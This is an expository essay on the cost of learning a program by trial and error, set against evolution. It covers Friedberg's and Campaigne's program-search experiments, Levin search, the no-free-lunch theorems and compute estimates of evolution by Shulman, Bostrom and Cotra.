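# Learning a program from nothing: the cost of evolution-scale trial and error, and what fast feedback changes

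## The argument, the reply and the quantities they depend on

A learner can find a behaviour, or a computer program, by trial and error without knowing in advance what it looks like. The learner tries something, finds out how well it did, and tries something else. Biological evolution works roughly like this, and so do many methods in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which a machine adjusts its own program without a programmer writing every instruction. Trial and error needs very little knowledge but a great many attempts, and researchers have worried about the resources those attempts require since the first decades of computing.

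Some argue, using evolution as the measure, that a machine that started with no knowledge would need about as many attempts as evolution made, and therefore millions of years. Others reply that a machine need not be in evolution's position, because it can receive richer feedback, finish each attempt much faster, and search for a good learner instead of a finished skill. They disagree about how much time and computation learning from nothing would take, which depends on several quantities that need separate names.

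### The basic terms

Suppose someone who has never baked wants to make a good loaf. The recipe has six settings (flour, water, salt, yeast, oven temperature and baking time), each with ten levels. Baking and tasting one loaf is a *trial*, which means running one candidate and judging how well it did. The *search space* is the set of all the candidates she could try, here a million recipes. If exactly one of them is good, the *density of solutions*, the fraction of the search space that solves the task, is one in a million. If she knows nothing about the problem except whether each loaf succeeds, she is carrying out an *unguided search*. Even if she never repeats a recipe, she will bake about half a million loaves on average to find the good one.

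*Feedback* is whatever the learner finds out during or after a trial. Suppose a more helpful taster marks each of the six settings right or wrong. The baker can then set everything to level one for the first loaf, level two for the second, and so on, and she will know the whole recipe after at most ten loaves. The search space and the density of solutions are unchanged, but the taster now does the *credit assignment* for her, which is the work of finding out which parts of a candidate caused its success or failure. With a taster who only shakes his head, she cannot tell whether the yeast, the water or the oven made a loaf flat.

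If the baker is a student at a cookery school, her mastering a recipe over many loaves is an *inner loop*, in which a learner learns a task. The school changes its course each year after seeing how quickly the last students learned. This is an *outer loop*, a search that changes the learner itself. Steven Byrnes draws a similar distinction in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. In the history of the brain, his inner algorithm is the one the brain runs, and his outer algorithm is natural selection, which edits the brain. His other example is a program that plays Pac-Man and a learning algorithm that edits it. His terms don't quite match the ones used here, because the playing program may learn nothing while it plays. In that case, his outer algorithm corresponds to the inner loop here, like one student practising one recipe without a school changing the course.

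### Turing's child machine

The reply originates in a 1950 proposal by the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he wanted a machine that could pass for a person in typed conversation, and he guessed that this would take a store of about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and calculated that sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away. He therefore suggested writing a program for a child's mind and educating it. He hoped that the child's brain contained "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that programmers would have little to write by hand.

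Turing did not expect the first child machine to be a good one. The experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, then build another and compare. He compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes in the machine to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped it would be "more expeditious than evolution", because survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage and an intelligent experimenter should be able to measure it sooner. An experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably also think of a change that would fix it, instead of waiting for a random mutation.

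These are good reasons to expect some saving, though Turing did not estimate how many child machines one would have to try. The point about tracing causes also relies on what the experimenter who redesigns the machine already knows, so even if the machine starts out nearly blank, the two together are not learning from nothing.

Turing also wrote that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments applied. He imagined a child who has to discover the text of "Casabianca", a recitation poem, by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess. He therefore wanted additional "unemotional" channels through which the teacher could give orders in a symbolic language. His own experiments had given him some reason to want them. *Child machines* (Proudfoot, 2017) describes one of his designs, in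 which a "pain" signal cancelled tentative lines of an incomplete program and a "pleasure" signal made them permanent. Turing worked through it by hand because he had no computer, and found that it learned so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching.

### Minsky's three options

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, came close to stating the argument from evolution in his 1961 survey *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. He began by observing that anyone who can check a proposed solution can, in principle, solve the problem by checking every possibility, but he added that this takes far too long for any real problem. The learner has to use what it knows in advance to choose its trials, and the results of earlier trials to choose later ones.

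Those results are hard to use when they consist only of wins and losses. Minsky quoted the computer scientist Allen Newell, who doubted that "win, lose, or draw" for a whole game of chess carried enough information to permit any learning in the time available. If a game involves a million internal decisions, it is hard to tell which of them led to the win. Giving each decision a millionth of the credit works only where the decisions are nearly independent, and machines built on that assumption could solve only easy problems. Minsky's cautionary example was an early program-writing machine by Richard Friedberg, which at first took about a thousand times longer than pure chance. Newell's remedy, which Minsky endorsed, was to break the task into goals and subgoals and to reward success at each.

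Minsky concluded from this that a learning system will not come to handle very hard problems unless someone prepares it with a graded sequence of easier ones. The system must be able to solve the first problem in reasonable time with its initial resources, the next by simple combinations of methods it developed on the first, and so on. The only two alternatives he allowed were to give the system advanced resources from the start or to rely on "fantastic exploratory processes found perhaps only in the history of organic evolution".

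Minsky called this a conviction and offered no proof that the list was complete. He also qualified it twice. In a footnote, he suggested that a machine might select its own training sequence from a complex environment if its designers made its abilities mature slowly. He also doubted that evolution was all that blind. Following the biologist Darlington, he thought that living things must have developed special mechanisms early on, such as the shuffling of genes in sexual reproduction, that keep together groups of genes which solve parts of a problem. If so, even evolution, the standard example of enormous exploration, had some help with credit assignment.

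Still, the argument from evolution gets its force from stipulating that the machine starts with nothing and that nobody arranges its lessons. The first stipulation rules out the advanced resources and the second rules out the graded sequence, so exploration on evolution's scale is the only one of the three options left.

### The premises on each side

Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Useful programs are rare. Only a minute fraction of the programs in the search space do anything that requires intelligence.
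2. A beginner with no knowledge has no grounds for preferring one candidate to another, so it can only guess and test.
3. Evolution is the known case in which guessing and testing produced intelligence.
4. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years.

Conclusion: a machine that starts from nothing and learns by trial and error would need trials on evolution's scale, and so millions of years.

Minsky himself used the fourth premise much later, in *Part VI. Common Sense*, a draft chapter of his book *The Emotion Machine*. He considered the suggestion that programmers might let baby machines evolve by mutation and competition, and replied that humans had taken hundreds of millions of years to evolve from the earliest vertebrate fish.

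The argument depends most on the second premise, which is true only of the first trial. After that the learner has a result, and whether it must keep guessing depends on how much it can learn from that result and on whether similar candidates tend to do similarly well. The third premise relies on a single success, which is poor evidence of how much searching success normally takes. The sample is also biased because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, any observers will find that intelligent life arose on their planet, however unlikely it was to arise on planets of that kind. Evolution's record on Earth may therefore understate how much searching such a process usually needs. It may also overstate what a better-designed search would need, so the premise gives a reference point but neither a minimum nor a maximum.

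The reply also has separable steps, and each concerns a different quantity:

1. Trials needed: a candidate can succeed in part, and a search that builds on partial successes needs far fewer trials than one that must hit on the whole solution at once.
2. Information per trial: a trial can yield much more than a pass or a fail, up to a correction for every step.
3. Starting point: the learner can begin with useful structure or knowledge.
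4. Object of the search: the search can look for a program that learns well, which then acquires the finished skills itself.
5. Time per trial: a machine can complete a trial in much less time than an animal takes to live and reproduce.

Conclusion: the total cost can fall from evolution's scale to something affordable.

The step about the starting point differs from the others on this list because it drops the argument's original condition that the machine starts from nothing. A defender of the argument can accept this step entirely and reply that the argument was never about machines with a head start. Several people who thought hard about child machines did drop the condition. McCarthy, in *The Well-Designed Child*, bet that a machine starting from a blank slate would need a lengthy process just to infer that three-dimensional objects exist, and he preferred to build such knowledge in.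 Minsky, in the same draft chapter, dismissed only baby-machine schemes that meant "starting from scratch", since a human baby begins with intricate ways to learn. He wrote that anyone who doubted this should try teaching a kitten to read and write.

### Two kinds of cost

The argument moves from a number of trials to a number of years, and this step needs care, because computation and time obey different formulas:

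compute = number of trials × compute per trial

wall-clock time = sequential depth × time per round

*Compute* is the total amount of calculation, and *wall-clock time* is the real time the learning takes. A *round* is a set of trials that can run in parallel because none depends on another's result. *Sequential depth* is the number of rounds that must run in sequence because each depends on the results of the one before.

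If a loaf takes three hours, baking half a million loaves in a single oven takes about 170 years. With a thousand ovens the baker finishes in about two months, and with a million she can try every recipe in one afternoon. Unguided search has almost no sequential depth, since no guess depends on an earlier one. But the baker uses the same amount of flour however many ovens she has, and for hard problems nobody can supply enough parallel hardware. Minsky put the number of move choices in a full search of chess at about 10^120, and said that a parallel computer made of all the particles in the galaxy would still take impossibly long.

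A search that learns from its results needs fewer trials than one that doesn't, but it often has to make them in order. Evolution is a search of this sort, because each generation has to wait for the survivors of the last one to grow up and reproduce. A larger population allows more trials in each generation but doesn't make the generation shorter. The hundreds of millions of years in the fourth premise are therefore the number of generations multiplied by the length of a generation, not the number of trials. If there were 300 million generations of one year each, a machine that ran each generation in one second would complete them all in nine and a half years. The conclusion about millions of years therefore follows only if the machine's generations last about as long as nature's. The worry about compute remains, because rerunning the process takes compute for every organism in every generation,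 however short the generations are.

In the reply, credit for partial success, richer feedback and a better starting point all reduce the number of trials. Richer feedback can make each trial take more work, because something has to produce the corrections. A taster who marks six settings does more work than one who shakes his head. Shorter trials reduce wall-clock time but not the number of trials, and they reduce compute only if each trial also takes less calculation. In an interview with Web of Stories, Minsky said that robotics researchers would make much faster progress if they simulated their robots as stick figures instead of building physical ones with motors.

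Each trial takes more work when the search is for a learner, because one trial of the outer loop contains many trials of the inner loop. If the cookery school tries twenty versions of its course, one a year, and a student bakes 300 loaves under each version, the search uses 6,000 loaves and takes twenty years. Enrolling more students would not shorten the search, since each revision depends on the previous year's results. The search is worthwhile only if graduates can then learn many new recipes by baking a few loaves of each.

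One also cannot simply multiply the savings together. If the baker already knows the right amount of salt, an unguided search shrinks tenfold, from a million recipes to a hundred thousand. But if she has the taster who marks every setting, knowing the salt doesn't reduce the number of loaves she may need, because finding the other five settings still takes up to ten.

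## Why blind search over programs becomes impossible so quickly

The baker's half a million loaves were invented, but Minsky's cautionary example, Richard Friedberg's program-writing machine, provides real figures for a search over computer programs. Friedberg, then a Harvard medical student, spent the summer of 1957 working on it at the IBM Research Center in Poughkeepsie. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'*, he wanted to find out whether such a machine would have to try an astronomical number of methods or would show some judgement.

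### Friedberg's learning machine

Friedberg used an IBM 704 to simulate a very simple computer, which he named Herman, together with a "Teacher" that checked Herman's results and a "Learner" that altered Herman's program. Minsky describes the procedure roughly like this:

1. A generator produces a random program of 64 instructions.
2. Herman runs the program on a small task, such as computing the AND of two stored bits (1 if both bits are 1, otherwise 0) and putting the answer in an assigned place.
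3. The Teacher notes whether the answer is right.
4. After a success, the Learner makes each instruction in the program more likely to turn up in the same location in later trials.

Friedberg intended each location to end up with the instruction that had most often accompanied a success. If this had worked, it would have replaced one enormous search over whole programs with 64 small searches over single instructions.

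The machine learned some extremely simple tasks, but it took about a thousand times as long as a machine that writes a new random program for every trial. Friedberg told The Harvard Crimson that he was not satisfied with how the successes came about, and that he was about as close to his ultimate goals as the first man to see paper stick to a comb was to inventing radio.

### Why the rewards made it slower than guessing

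In *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) tried to improve the machine and attributed part of its failure to what Minsky called the "mesa phenomenon". In a space of programs, a small change usually makes either no difference to performance or a very large one, so the landscape consists of flat tablelands with cliffs between them. A learner that changes one instruction at a time wanders on a tableland and learns nothing about where the cliffs are.

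That explains why the machine did no better than chance. It did worse than chance because successive trials were so alike. A program with one altered instruction still shares 63 instructions with the program that just failed, and if one of those erases the answer, the new program will fail for the same reason. A new random program would not carry over that mistake.

A landscape can also steer a search away from the best solution. Bremermann (1962), in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, gives an example with two switches. The score is 1/2 with both off, 0 with only one on, and 1 with both on. A search that starts with both off, flips one switch at a time and keeps only improvements will never leave that starting point, which Bremermann called a point of stagnation. With many switches, the search may have to flip any number of them together to escape, and the number of combinations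 to try grows exponentially again.

Minsky thought the main problem was credit assignment. An instruction does nothing useful by itself, so credit for a working program should go to groups of instructions that perform a function together, such as subroutines. Crediting instructions individually can reinforce a bad program. In the AND task with random input bits, for example, a program that always answers 0 is right three times out of four, so a machine that rewards every instruction present at a success will keep rewarding that program's instructions even though the program ignores its input.

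Campaigne (1959), in *Some Experiments in Machine Learning*, found the same pattern with a different simulated machine. Most of his programs had sixteen instructions of four types (load, store, complement and jump), and the usual task was to copy a word from one place in memory to another. He compared three ways of changing a program after it failed. Rewriting the whole program at random led to success after about 2,500 errors. Rewriting one instruction at a time, in turn, took about 6,000 trials. Choosing which instruction to rewrite by "success numbers", a simplified version of Friedberg's rewards, took over 100,000. In one set of runs, 38 per cent of the trials were right by accident, so a scheme that rewards instructions for apparent successes will often reward them for luck.

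The spread of Campaigne's results also looks like the product of chance. In forty runs with programs of only two instructions, the fastest took 20 trials and the slowest took 3,198. Forty people each rolling dice until the same rare throw came up would show about the same spread. Campaigne put "learning" in quotation marks and described it as abrupt, a flash of insight.

Friedberg and colleagues compared versions of their improved machine with and without the scoring of instructions, and concluded that scoring could aid learning. Minsky replied that the changes to the machine had merely enlarged its jumps through program space. Larger jumps brought it closer to random guessing, but it remained a little worse than chance even with some useful instructions supplied at the start. Both claims can be true, since a machine with scoring can beat the same machine without it while both do worse than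 guessing. But the number of trials that learning takes should be compared with the number that guessing takes, and by that measure scoring brought no savings.

Friedberg and colleagues did succeed by dividing the problem. They treated debugging a program as a search and worked through its parts in order of difficulty. Minsky accepted this as a success but pointed out that it used no reinforcement.

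### How the cost multiplies

Campaigne estimated that Friedberg's original method made several hundred thousand errors before its first success, on one of the simplest tasks Friedberg could imagine. He argued that a task combining two such tasks would take several hundred thousand times as long, perhaps a million computer hours.

The reasoning is elementary probability. Suppose that one random program in 300,000 performs task A, that one in 300,000 performs task B, and that whether a program performs A has no bearing on whether it performs B. Then one in 300,000 × 300,000 performs both. If the learner finds out only whether the whole program passed, a program that performs A and fails at B looks exactly like a program that does nothing, and the search throws it away. On a machine that runs 1,000 trials a second, the average cost is:

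| Parts in the task | Average number of trials | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | 5 minutes |
| 2 | 90 billion | about 3 years |
| 3 | 27 million billion | about 860,000 years |

So a search for a program that combines three trivial tasks, judged only on the combined result, already takes close to the millions of years in the argument from evolution.

The figure of 300,000 may be too high, however, because it reflects the number of errors made by Friedberg's machine, which was much slower than chance. If the factor of a thousand applies to the same runs, blind guessing would have found a solution after a few hundred trials, and the true density was nearer one in 300. At that density, three parts take under eight hours, but six take about 23,000 years and seven take about seven million. The lower figure therefore only delays the explosion by a few parts.

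The assumption that the parts are independent could be wrong in either direction. Two tasks may need some of the same instructions, which would make programs that perform both more common than the multiplication implies, or the parts may interfere with each other, which would make such programs rarer. Campaigne suspected similar interference within a single task, because giving programs more time to run helped surprisingly little. He thought the extra time might let a program destroy what it had already accomplished.

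Campaigne hoped to build each new program from two successful ones, taking lines from each as a child takes genes from two parents, so that the numbers of trials for the separate requirements would add instead of multiplying. Two parts would then take ten minutes instead of three years. Bremermann tried a related "mating" scheme on numerical problems. It achieved nothing spectacular on systems of linear equations. He also tried it on linear programming, which means minimizing a linear function under linear constraints. With four variables or fewer, it came close to the solution in a few seconds, but with eight, the whole population tended to drift to one boundary and stick there. Combining candidates is therefore not enough by itself to make the numbers of trials add instead of multiplying.

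### What faster hardware can buy

Running the three-part blind search on a million machines would cut it from 860,000 years to about ten months, but adding a fourth part would bring it back to more than 250,000 years. Each additional part multiplies the computing power needed by 300,000, and no industry can keep supplying increases of that size.

Bremermann tried to work out where physics would stop them. His argument combines two facts. A computer of a given mass has a limited amount of energy with which to represent information, by Einstein's equation E = mc². And by Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, a machine that has less time to measure an energy level can measure it less precisely, so it can distinguish fewer levels. Dividing the available energy by Planck's constant h gives the maximum rate:

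bits per second ≤ mc² / h, or less than 2 × 10^47 for each gram of computer

Bremermann offered this as a conjecture and admitted that his argument did not cover every ramification. He also called the bound generous, since real machines need part of their mass for measuring and part of their capacity for guarding against errors. He valued the bound for its universality, since it applies to brains as well as computers, and to parallel machines as well as serial ones.

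By Bremermann's limit, a computer with the mass of the Earth, running for the age of the Earth, could process at most about 10^93 bits. If it could test a program by processing a single bit, which is unrealistically few, it could manage a task of at most sixteen parts at a density of one in 300,000 per part. Even if the limit were too low by a factor of a billion, the computer could manage only one or two more parts.

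### Density matters more than size

The time blind search takes to find a working program depends on what fraction of the possible programs work. The total number of programs only determines how long it would take to list them all. Bremermann made a similar argument from size when he noted that a grid of 100 by 100 black or white cells has more than 10^3,000 possible patterns. But half of those patterns have a black cell in the top left corner, and random search finds one of them in about two tries.

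Campaigne's experiment shows that a random search can find a working program long before it could test every possible one. Each of his sixteen instructions had 64 alternatives, which makes 2^96 possible programs, or about 8 × 10^28. Testing them all at 1,000 trials a second would take over two billion billion years. Judging from his results, though, Campaigne estimated that about 2^84 of these programs performed the task. That is one in 4,096, so a random search at the same speed should succeed in about four seconds.

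He also varied the length of the program. With two instructions, the median run took about 550 trials. With sixteen, the medians ranged from about 1,600 to 9,300, depending on the task and the method. The search space is far larger for the longer programs, but the search took only about three to seventeen times as long, because the extra instructions were mostly harmless filler and the number of working programs grew almost as fast as the number of failures. Friedberg's machine showed the same effect on a larger scale. In Campaigne's code, there would be 2^384 possible 64-instruction programs, more than Bremermann's Earth-sized computer could list, yet an ordinary 1950s computer found working ones.

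The first premise of the argument from evolution, that useful programs are rare, is therefore a claim about density. A large search space is no evidence for it, and it has to be checked task by task. Copying a word is about as easy as a task can be, so Campaigne's one in 4,096 is very weak evidence about programs that need intelligence. The AutoML-Zero project at Google later measured densities for small programs that learn. The multiplication argument does support the claim that density falls as tasks get harder, because each further requirement that gives no credit by itself divides the density again.

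### Levin's universal search

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a search method that makes this relation exact. It works on any problem where a proposed answer can be checked quickly. Programs are written as strings of bits, in a code where no complete program is the beginning of another. The search proceeds in rounds, and in round *k* it runs every program of length *l*, up to *k* bits, for 2^(*k* − *l*) steps and checks its output. Each extra bit of length halves the time a program gets in a round, and each new round doubles it.

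Levin's search comes with a guarantee. If some program of length *l* produces a correct answer in *t* steps, including the check, then the search finds an answer within

4 × 2^*l* × *t* steps,

apart from the overhead of simulating the programs. This holds although nobody knows in advance which program will work, and it holds for every successful program at once, so the search benefits from whichever has the best combination of shortness and speed. The factor 2^*l* also stays the same as the problems get bigger. If a short program can sort lists, then Levin's search sorts a list of a billion items at a fixed multiple of that program's own time.

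The fixed multiple is usually enormous. For a program of 12 bits it is 4,096, not counting the small factor of four. For a program of 320 bits, the length of forty characters of ordinary text, it is about 2 × 10^96, which is too large for the Earth-sized computer.

The 12-bit case also suggests why Campaigne found the density he did. Copying a word takes a load and a store, each chosen from 64 alternatives, so specifying both takes 12 bits. If the other fourteen instructions do no harm, about one program in 4,096 will work. More generally, if an *l*-bit solution still works when filler is added, the padded versions make up at least 2^(−*l*) of all the longer programs. Tasks with short solutions therefore have dense solutions. When the shortest solution is long, this argument no longer guarantees a useful density, which is all a blind search can rely on.

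Without knowledge, a cleverer schedule can't remove the exponential factor, because all the programs must share the same total running time. There are 2^*l* strings of *l* bits, so a program of that length can receive on average at most a 2^(−*l*) share. Giving one program more time means giving others less, and a searcher who knows nothing has no reason to favour any of them. A searcher who knows something can divide the time very unequally. Minsky mentions a suggestion by McCarthy that a list of programs should give an early place to combinations of functions that have already appeared on it. Minsky thought this important because of a result by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory: an average switching circuit with *n* inputs needs about 2^*n*/*n* contacts, which is impractically many for large *n*. Minsky explained that engineers don't usually run into this problem because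 they build their machines out of functions they have already found useful.

The searcher also cannot avoid running the candidates by inspecting their text. Teytaud (2006), in *Why Simulation-Based Approachs with Combined Fitness are a Good Approach*, proves that no program can take an arbitrary working program and reliably return an equivalent one of nearly minimal length, however loosely one defines "nearly". He also derives lower limits on the time automatic programming takes that are close to the time needed to simulate the candidates. These results concern methods that must work for all programs. A particular family of problems may well have a shortcut, and if a short program implements it, Levin's search will eventually find and use it.

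### What the no-free-lunch theorems show

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s, concern the average performance of search methods over every possible way of assigning scores to candidates, with each assignment weighted equally. If the sets of candidates and possible scores are finite, any two methods that never test the same candidate twice have the same average performance after the same number of trials, however performance is measured from the scores they have seen. People sometimes cite the theorems as proof that no search method can beat blind guessing, which is a much broader claim.

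The proof rests on the fact that, when all assignments of good and bad count equally, testing one candidate reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are three recipes, each either good or bad, which makes eight possible assignments. If the baker tries the first recipe and finds it good, four assignments remain, and the second recipe is good in exactly two of them. The chance would also be one half if the first recipe were bad. A method that keeps close to its best results therefore does no better on average than one that deliberately avoids them.

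One version of this applies directly to the argument from evolution. If exactly one of *N* candidates succeeds, and each is equally likely to be the one, then every method that avoids repeats needs (*N* + 1)/2 trials on average. If one recipe in a million is good, the baker needs about half a million loaves on average to find it. Under these conditions, the second premise, that a beginner can only guess and test, can be proved.

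The theorems hold only under very strong conditions, though. They don't rule out one method doing better than another on a particular task, or on the tasks that people and animals actually face. They also count only trials, so one method may still need less computing time per trial. Christopher Schumacher, Michael Vose and Darrell Whitley showed in 2001 that the equality holds for a set of tasks exactly when shuffling the scores among the candidates always produces a task in the set. Few realistic sets of tasks meet this condition. The test for copying a word takes a few lines to write down, while nearly all the ways of assigning a pass or a fail to Campaigne's 2^96 programs can't be described more briefly than by listing all 2^96 results. If the tasks that matter have regularities that such a list lacks, a learner that exploits those regularities can do better than guessing, and the theorems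 don't limit how much better.

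## How much trial and error evolution used

Evolution is the only known search that started with no knowledge and arrived at human intelligence, so the argument from evolution uses the number of trials evolution made to gauge how many such a search needs. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. Each creature was a trial of its genes, judged by whether it left descendants.

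Even 10^40 trials are far too few for an unguided search. A blind search of that length is likely to succeed only if at least one candidate in about 10^40 works. That is the density of a solution that takes 133 bits to specify, or about seventeen characters of ordinary text. The human genome holds about six billion bits. Many of them can vary without harm, and nobody knows how many must be right for a brain to grow, but if the number is much greater than 133, blind guessing would almost certainly have failed. Baum gave his estimate while arguing that evolution could not have worked by brute force. The third premise of the argument, that guessing and testing produced intelligence, therefore holds only if "guessing" includes making small changes to something that already works.

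The number of trials also depends on which creatures one counts. Winfield (2014), in *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution*, counted only the populations from which humans descend. He divided human ancestry into seven stages, from single-celled organisms to hominids, and gave each a generation time and a population size. The population sizes, which he admits are little more than guesses, include 1,000 for hominids and other primates, 10,000 for earlier mammals and vertebrates, and 100,000 for the first many-celled animals. Multiplying his figures gives about twenty trillion many-celled individuals over some 1.25 billion generations. A machine that simulated one generation per second would take about forty years to run that many generations.

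### Shulman and Bostrom's estimate

A number of creatures is not yet a cost, because simulating a worm takes far less work than simulating an ape. Computer scientists measure such work in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the speed of a machine in FLOPS, the number of such operations per second. In an evolutionary search, a computer usually spends most of its effort on the fitness function, the test that scores the candidates. If the candidates are supposed to be intelligent, the test plausibly has to simulate how their brains develop, learn and think. Shulman and Bostrom therefore counted neurons, in these steps:

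1. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. Most small insects have only a few thousand neurons, but Shulman and Bostrom gave each one as many as a fruit fly, about 10^5, in order to err on the high side. This makes 10^24 neurons.
2. They multiplied by ten to cover birds, reptiles, mammals, small crustaceans and other animals, which makes 10^25. Humans hardly affect the total. Before farming, all human brains together had fewer than 10^18 neurons.
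3. They let these neurons run for a billion years, which is longer than nervous systems have existed.
4. They multiplied by the cost of simulating a neuron. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOPS and an electrically realistic one, the Hodgkin-Huxley model, takes 1.2 million. Models that divide each neuron into many compartments cost a further thousand to ten thousand times as much. Models that treat groups of neurons as units cost a hundred to a thousand times less than the very simple one.

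To complete the whole billion years in one year, they concluded, a computer would need a speed of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so one can convert the speed into a total:

| Model of the neuron | FLOPS per neuron | Speed needed for a one-year run | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest abstract model | 1 | 10^34 FLOPS | 3 × 10^41 |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 FLOPS | 3 × 10^44 |
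| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2 million | 10^40 FLOPS | 4 × 10^47 |
| Most detailed model | 12 billion | 10^44 FLOPS | 4 × 10^51 |

The upper end agrees with their published range, but the lower end is a thousand times higher than theirs. Their lower figure of 10^31 would require simulating each neuron with only one operation every seventeen minutes, and every model they list needs more than that. They may have subtracted the saving from abstract models twice.

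Shulman and Bostrom wrote that even a century of growth in computing speed would not close the gap between existing computers and the speed required. The corrected figure of 10^34 FLOPS supports that conclusion better than their own figure of 10^31. In 2012 the fastest supercomputer, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOPS, and commodity computers took about 6.7 years to become ten times faster. At that rate, a century would bring almost fifteen tenfold increases, just about enough to reach 10^31. Reaching 10^34 would take about 120 years.

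The remaining range of ten orders of magnitude (a factor of ten billion) comes entirely from the choice of neuron model. It would narrow if researchers found out how much of a neuron's activity matters for thinking, but not if they counted more insects.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

Eight years later, Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate for a forecast of when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used several quantities from biology as reference points, or anchors, for the computation that training such an AI might take. (TAI stands for "transformative AI".) Her evolution anchor is the computation that all animal brains performed from the first neurons to modern humans:

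10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOPS per animal = 10^41 FLOP

Cotra took the nematode, a tiny worm, as the typical animal in this calculation because nematodes are so numerous that their brains together do about as much computing as all human brains today, and because there were no humans for most of evolutionary history.

Cotra's result is close to the top row of the table above, which uses the neuron model that needs the least computation. Both imply about 10^25 operations per second of evolution, though the agreement is partly luck. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so Cotra's worms have about 3 × 10^23 neurons in total, each performing some thirty operations a second. Shulman and Bostrom's estimate in the top row has about thirty times as many neurons, each performing about a thirtieth as many operations a second.

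Cotra's report gives the evolution anchor as 10^41 FLOP, derived from the three factors above. Scott Alexander's retrospective on her forecast, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), misstates it as 10^45. The larger number matches a separate estimate by Ege Erdil, which Ahuja and Schmidt describe in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, though the match may be a coincidence.

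For comparison, Ahuja and Schmidt quote an estimate by the research organisation Epoch that training the language model GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. At Cotra's rate, evolution used that much computation in two seconds. A training run a hundred times larger would equal three and a half minutes of evolution, and 10^41 FLOP would still be about fifty trillion times more than that run. Alexander reports another Epoch figure, that the computation available for training grows 3.6-fold a year. If that growth continued, training runs would go from GPT-4's size to 10^41 FLOP in about 28 years, but it would have to continue through nearly sixteen orders of magnitude.

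The comparison also provides evidence that evolution used more computation than human methods would need. Cotra pointed out that AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, took less computation to train than animal brains performed in one second of evolution. If human methods were only as efficient as natural selection, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which probably resembled tiny jellyfish. The same reasoning applies more strongly to GPT-4, whose training used as much computation as two seconds of evolution. But GPT-4 learned from an enormous quantity of text written by people, and evolution had already used far more computation to produce those people, so GPT-4 provides little evidence about how much computation it takes to start from nothing.

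### What a deliberate search could save

Someone who reran evolution in order to produce intelligence could leave much of it out. Computers run on electricity, so nobody would have to evolve the chemistry by which cells obtain energy, which may have used up a large share of all the selection in Earth's history. Shulman and Bostrom list several further inefficiencies:

- Natural selection favours intelligence only where it pays. A larger brain uses more energy and may delay maturity, and in a very deadly environment an animal may not live long enough to benefit from what it learns.
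- Much selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, as in the endless contest between immune systems and parasites.
- Organisms keep producing mutations that have always been lethal, and evolution makes no use of the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects.
- A population can get stuck on a design that no small change improves. A human experimenter could notice this and alter the conditions, or provide a smooth series of harder and harder intelligence tests.

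Cotra adds that population sizes in nature depend on how many animals a habitat can feed, and are probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Survival is also a very noisy test of ability, because a clever animal can still die in a flood. An experimenter could test for the desired abilities much more directly.

All of these savings seem real, but nobody knows their size. Shulman and Bostrom write that they could come to 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A saving of 5 orders of magnitude would reduce Cotra's estimate from 10^41 FLOP to 10^36, which is still far too much to be practical. A saving of 10 would leave 10^31, and a saving of 25 would leave 10^16, which the K computer could have performed in one second in 2012. Nobody evolved a human-level mind on that computer in a second, or even in a year, so the largest saving can't be right for Cotra's estimate, the lowest. It could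 still be right for the highest estimate, where it would leave about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, some twenty times as much as GPT-4 used.

Winfield's population figures allow a rough check on the saving from smaller populations. Suppose that every many-celled animal in his table had a modern human brain, which Cotra puts at 10^15 FLOPS, and ran it from birth until it reproduced. The total would be about 5 × 10^35 FLOP. This is a generous estimate, since most of these animals were worms and fish, but it is still more than five orders of magnitude below Cotra's 10^41. So most of her figure comes from assuming that an enormous population had to be alive all along.

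It is hard to say whether leaving that population out is justified. Winfield discounted all the plants and insects that branched off from the human line, but he called his result a lower bound because human ancestors ate plants and insects. He thinks nobody can know how much of Earth's life was necessary for humans to evolve, because species create the conditions to which other species adapt.

### The cost of the surroundings

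The estimates so far include the computation needed to simulate brains, but not the computation needed to simulate anything the brains could see, touch or eat. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, objects that one can't work out what a neuron does without its inputs, and that those inputs come from a world that also has to be simulated. Similarly, training a program to play Go requires computing the state of the board as well as running the program. Natural selection took place in the physical world, so its environment didn't have to be computed.

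Sempere offered two reference points for the extra computation without trying to settle on a figure. The game Minecraft takes about 5 × 10^11 FLOPS, while simulating a planet in as much detail as weather forecasters simulate the atmosphere might exceed the power of existing supercomputers. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated the computation needed to run one copy of each kind of simulation for all of Cotra's 10^16 seconds. Minecraft would add 5 × 10^27 FLOP and an atmospheric simulation on the Japanese Earth Simulator would add 4 × 10^29 FLOP, both negligible compared with 10^41.

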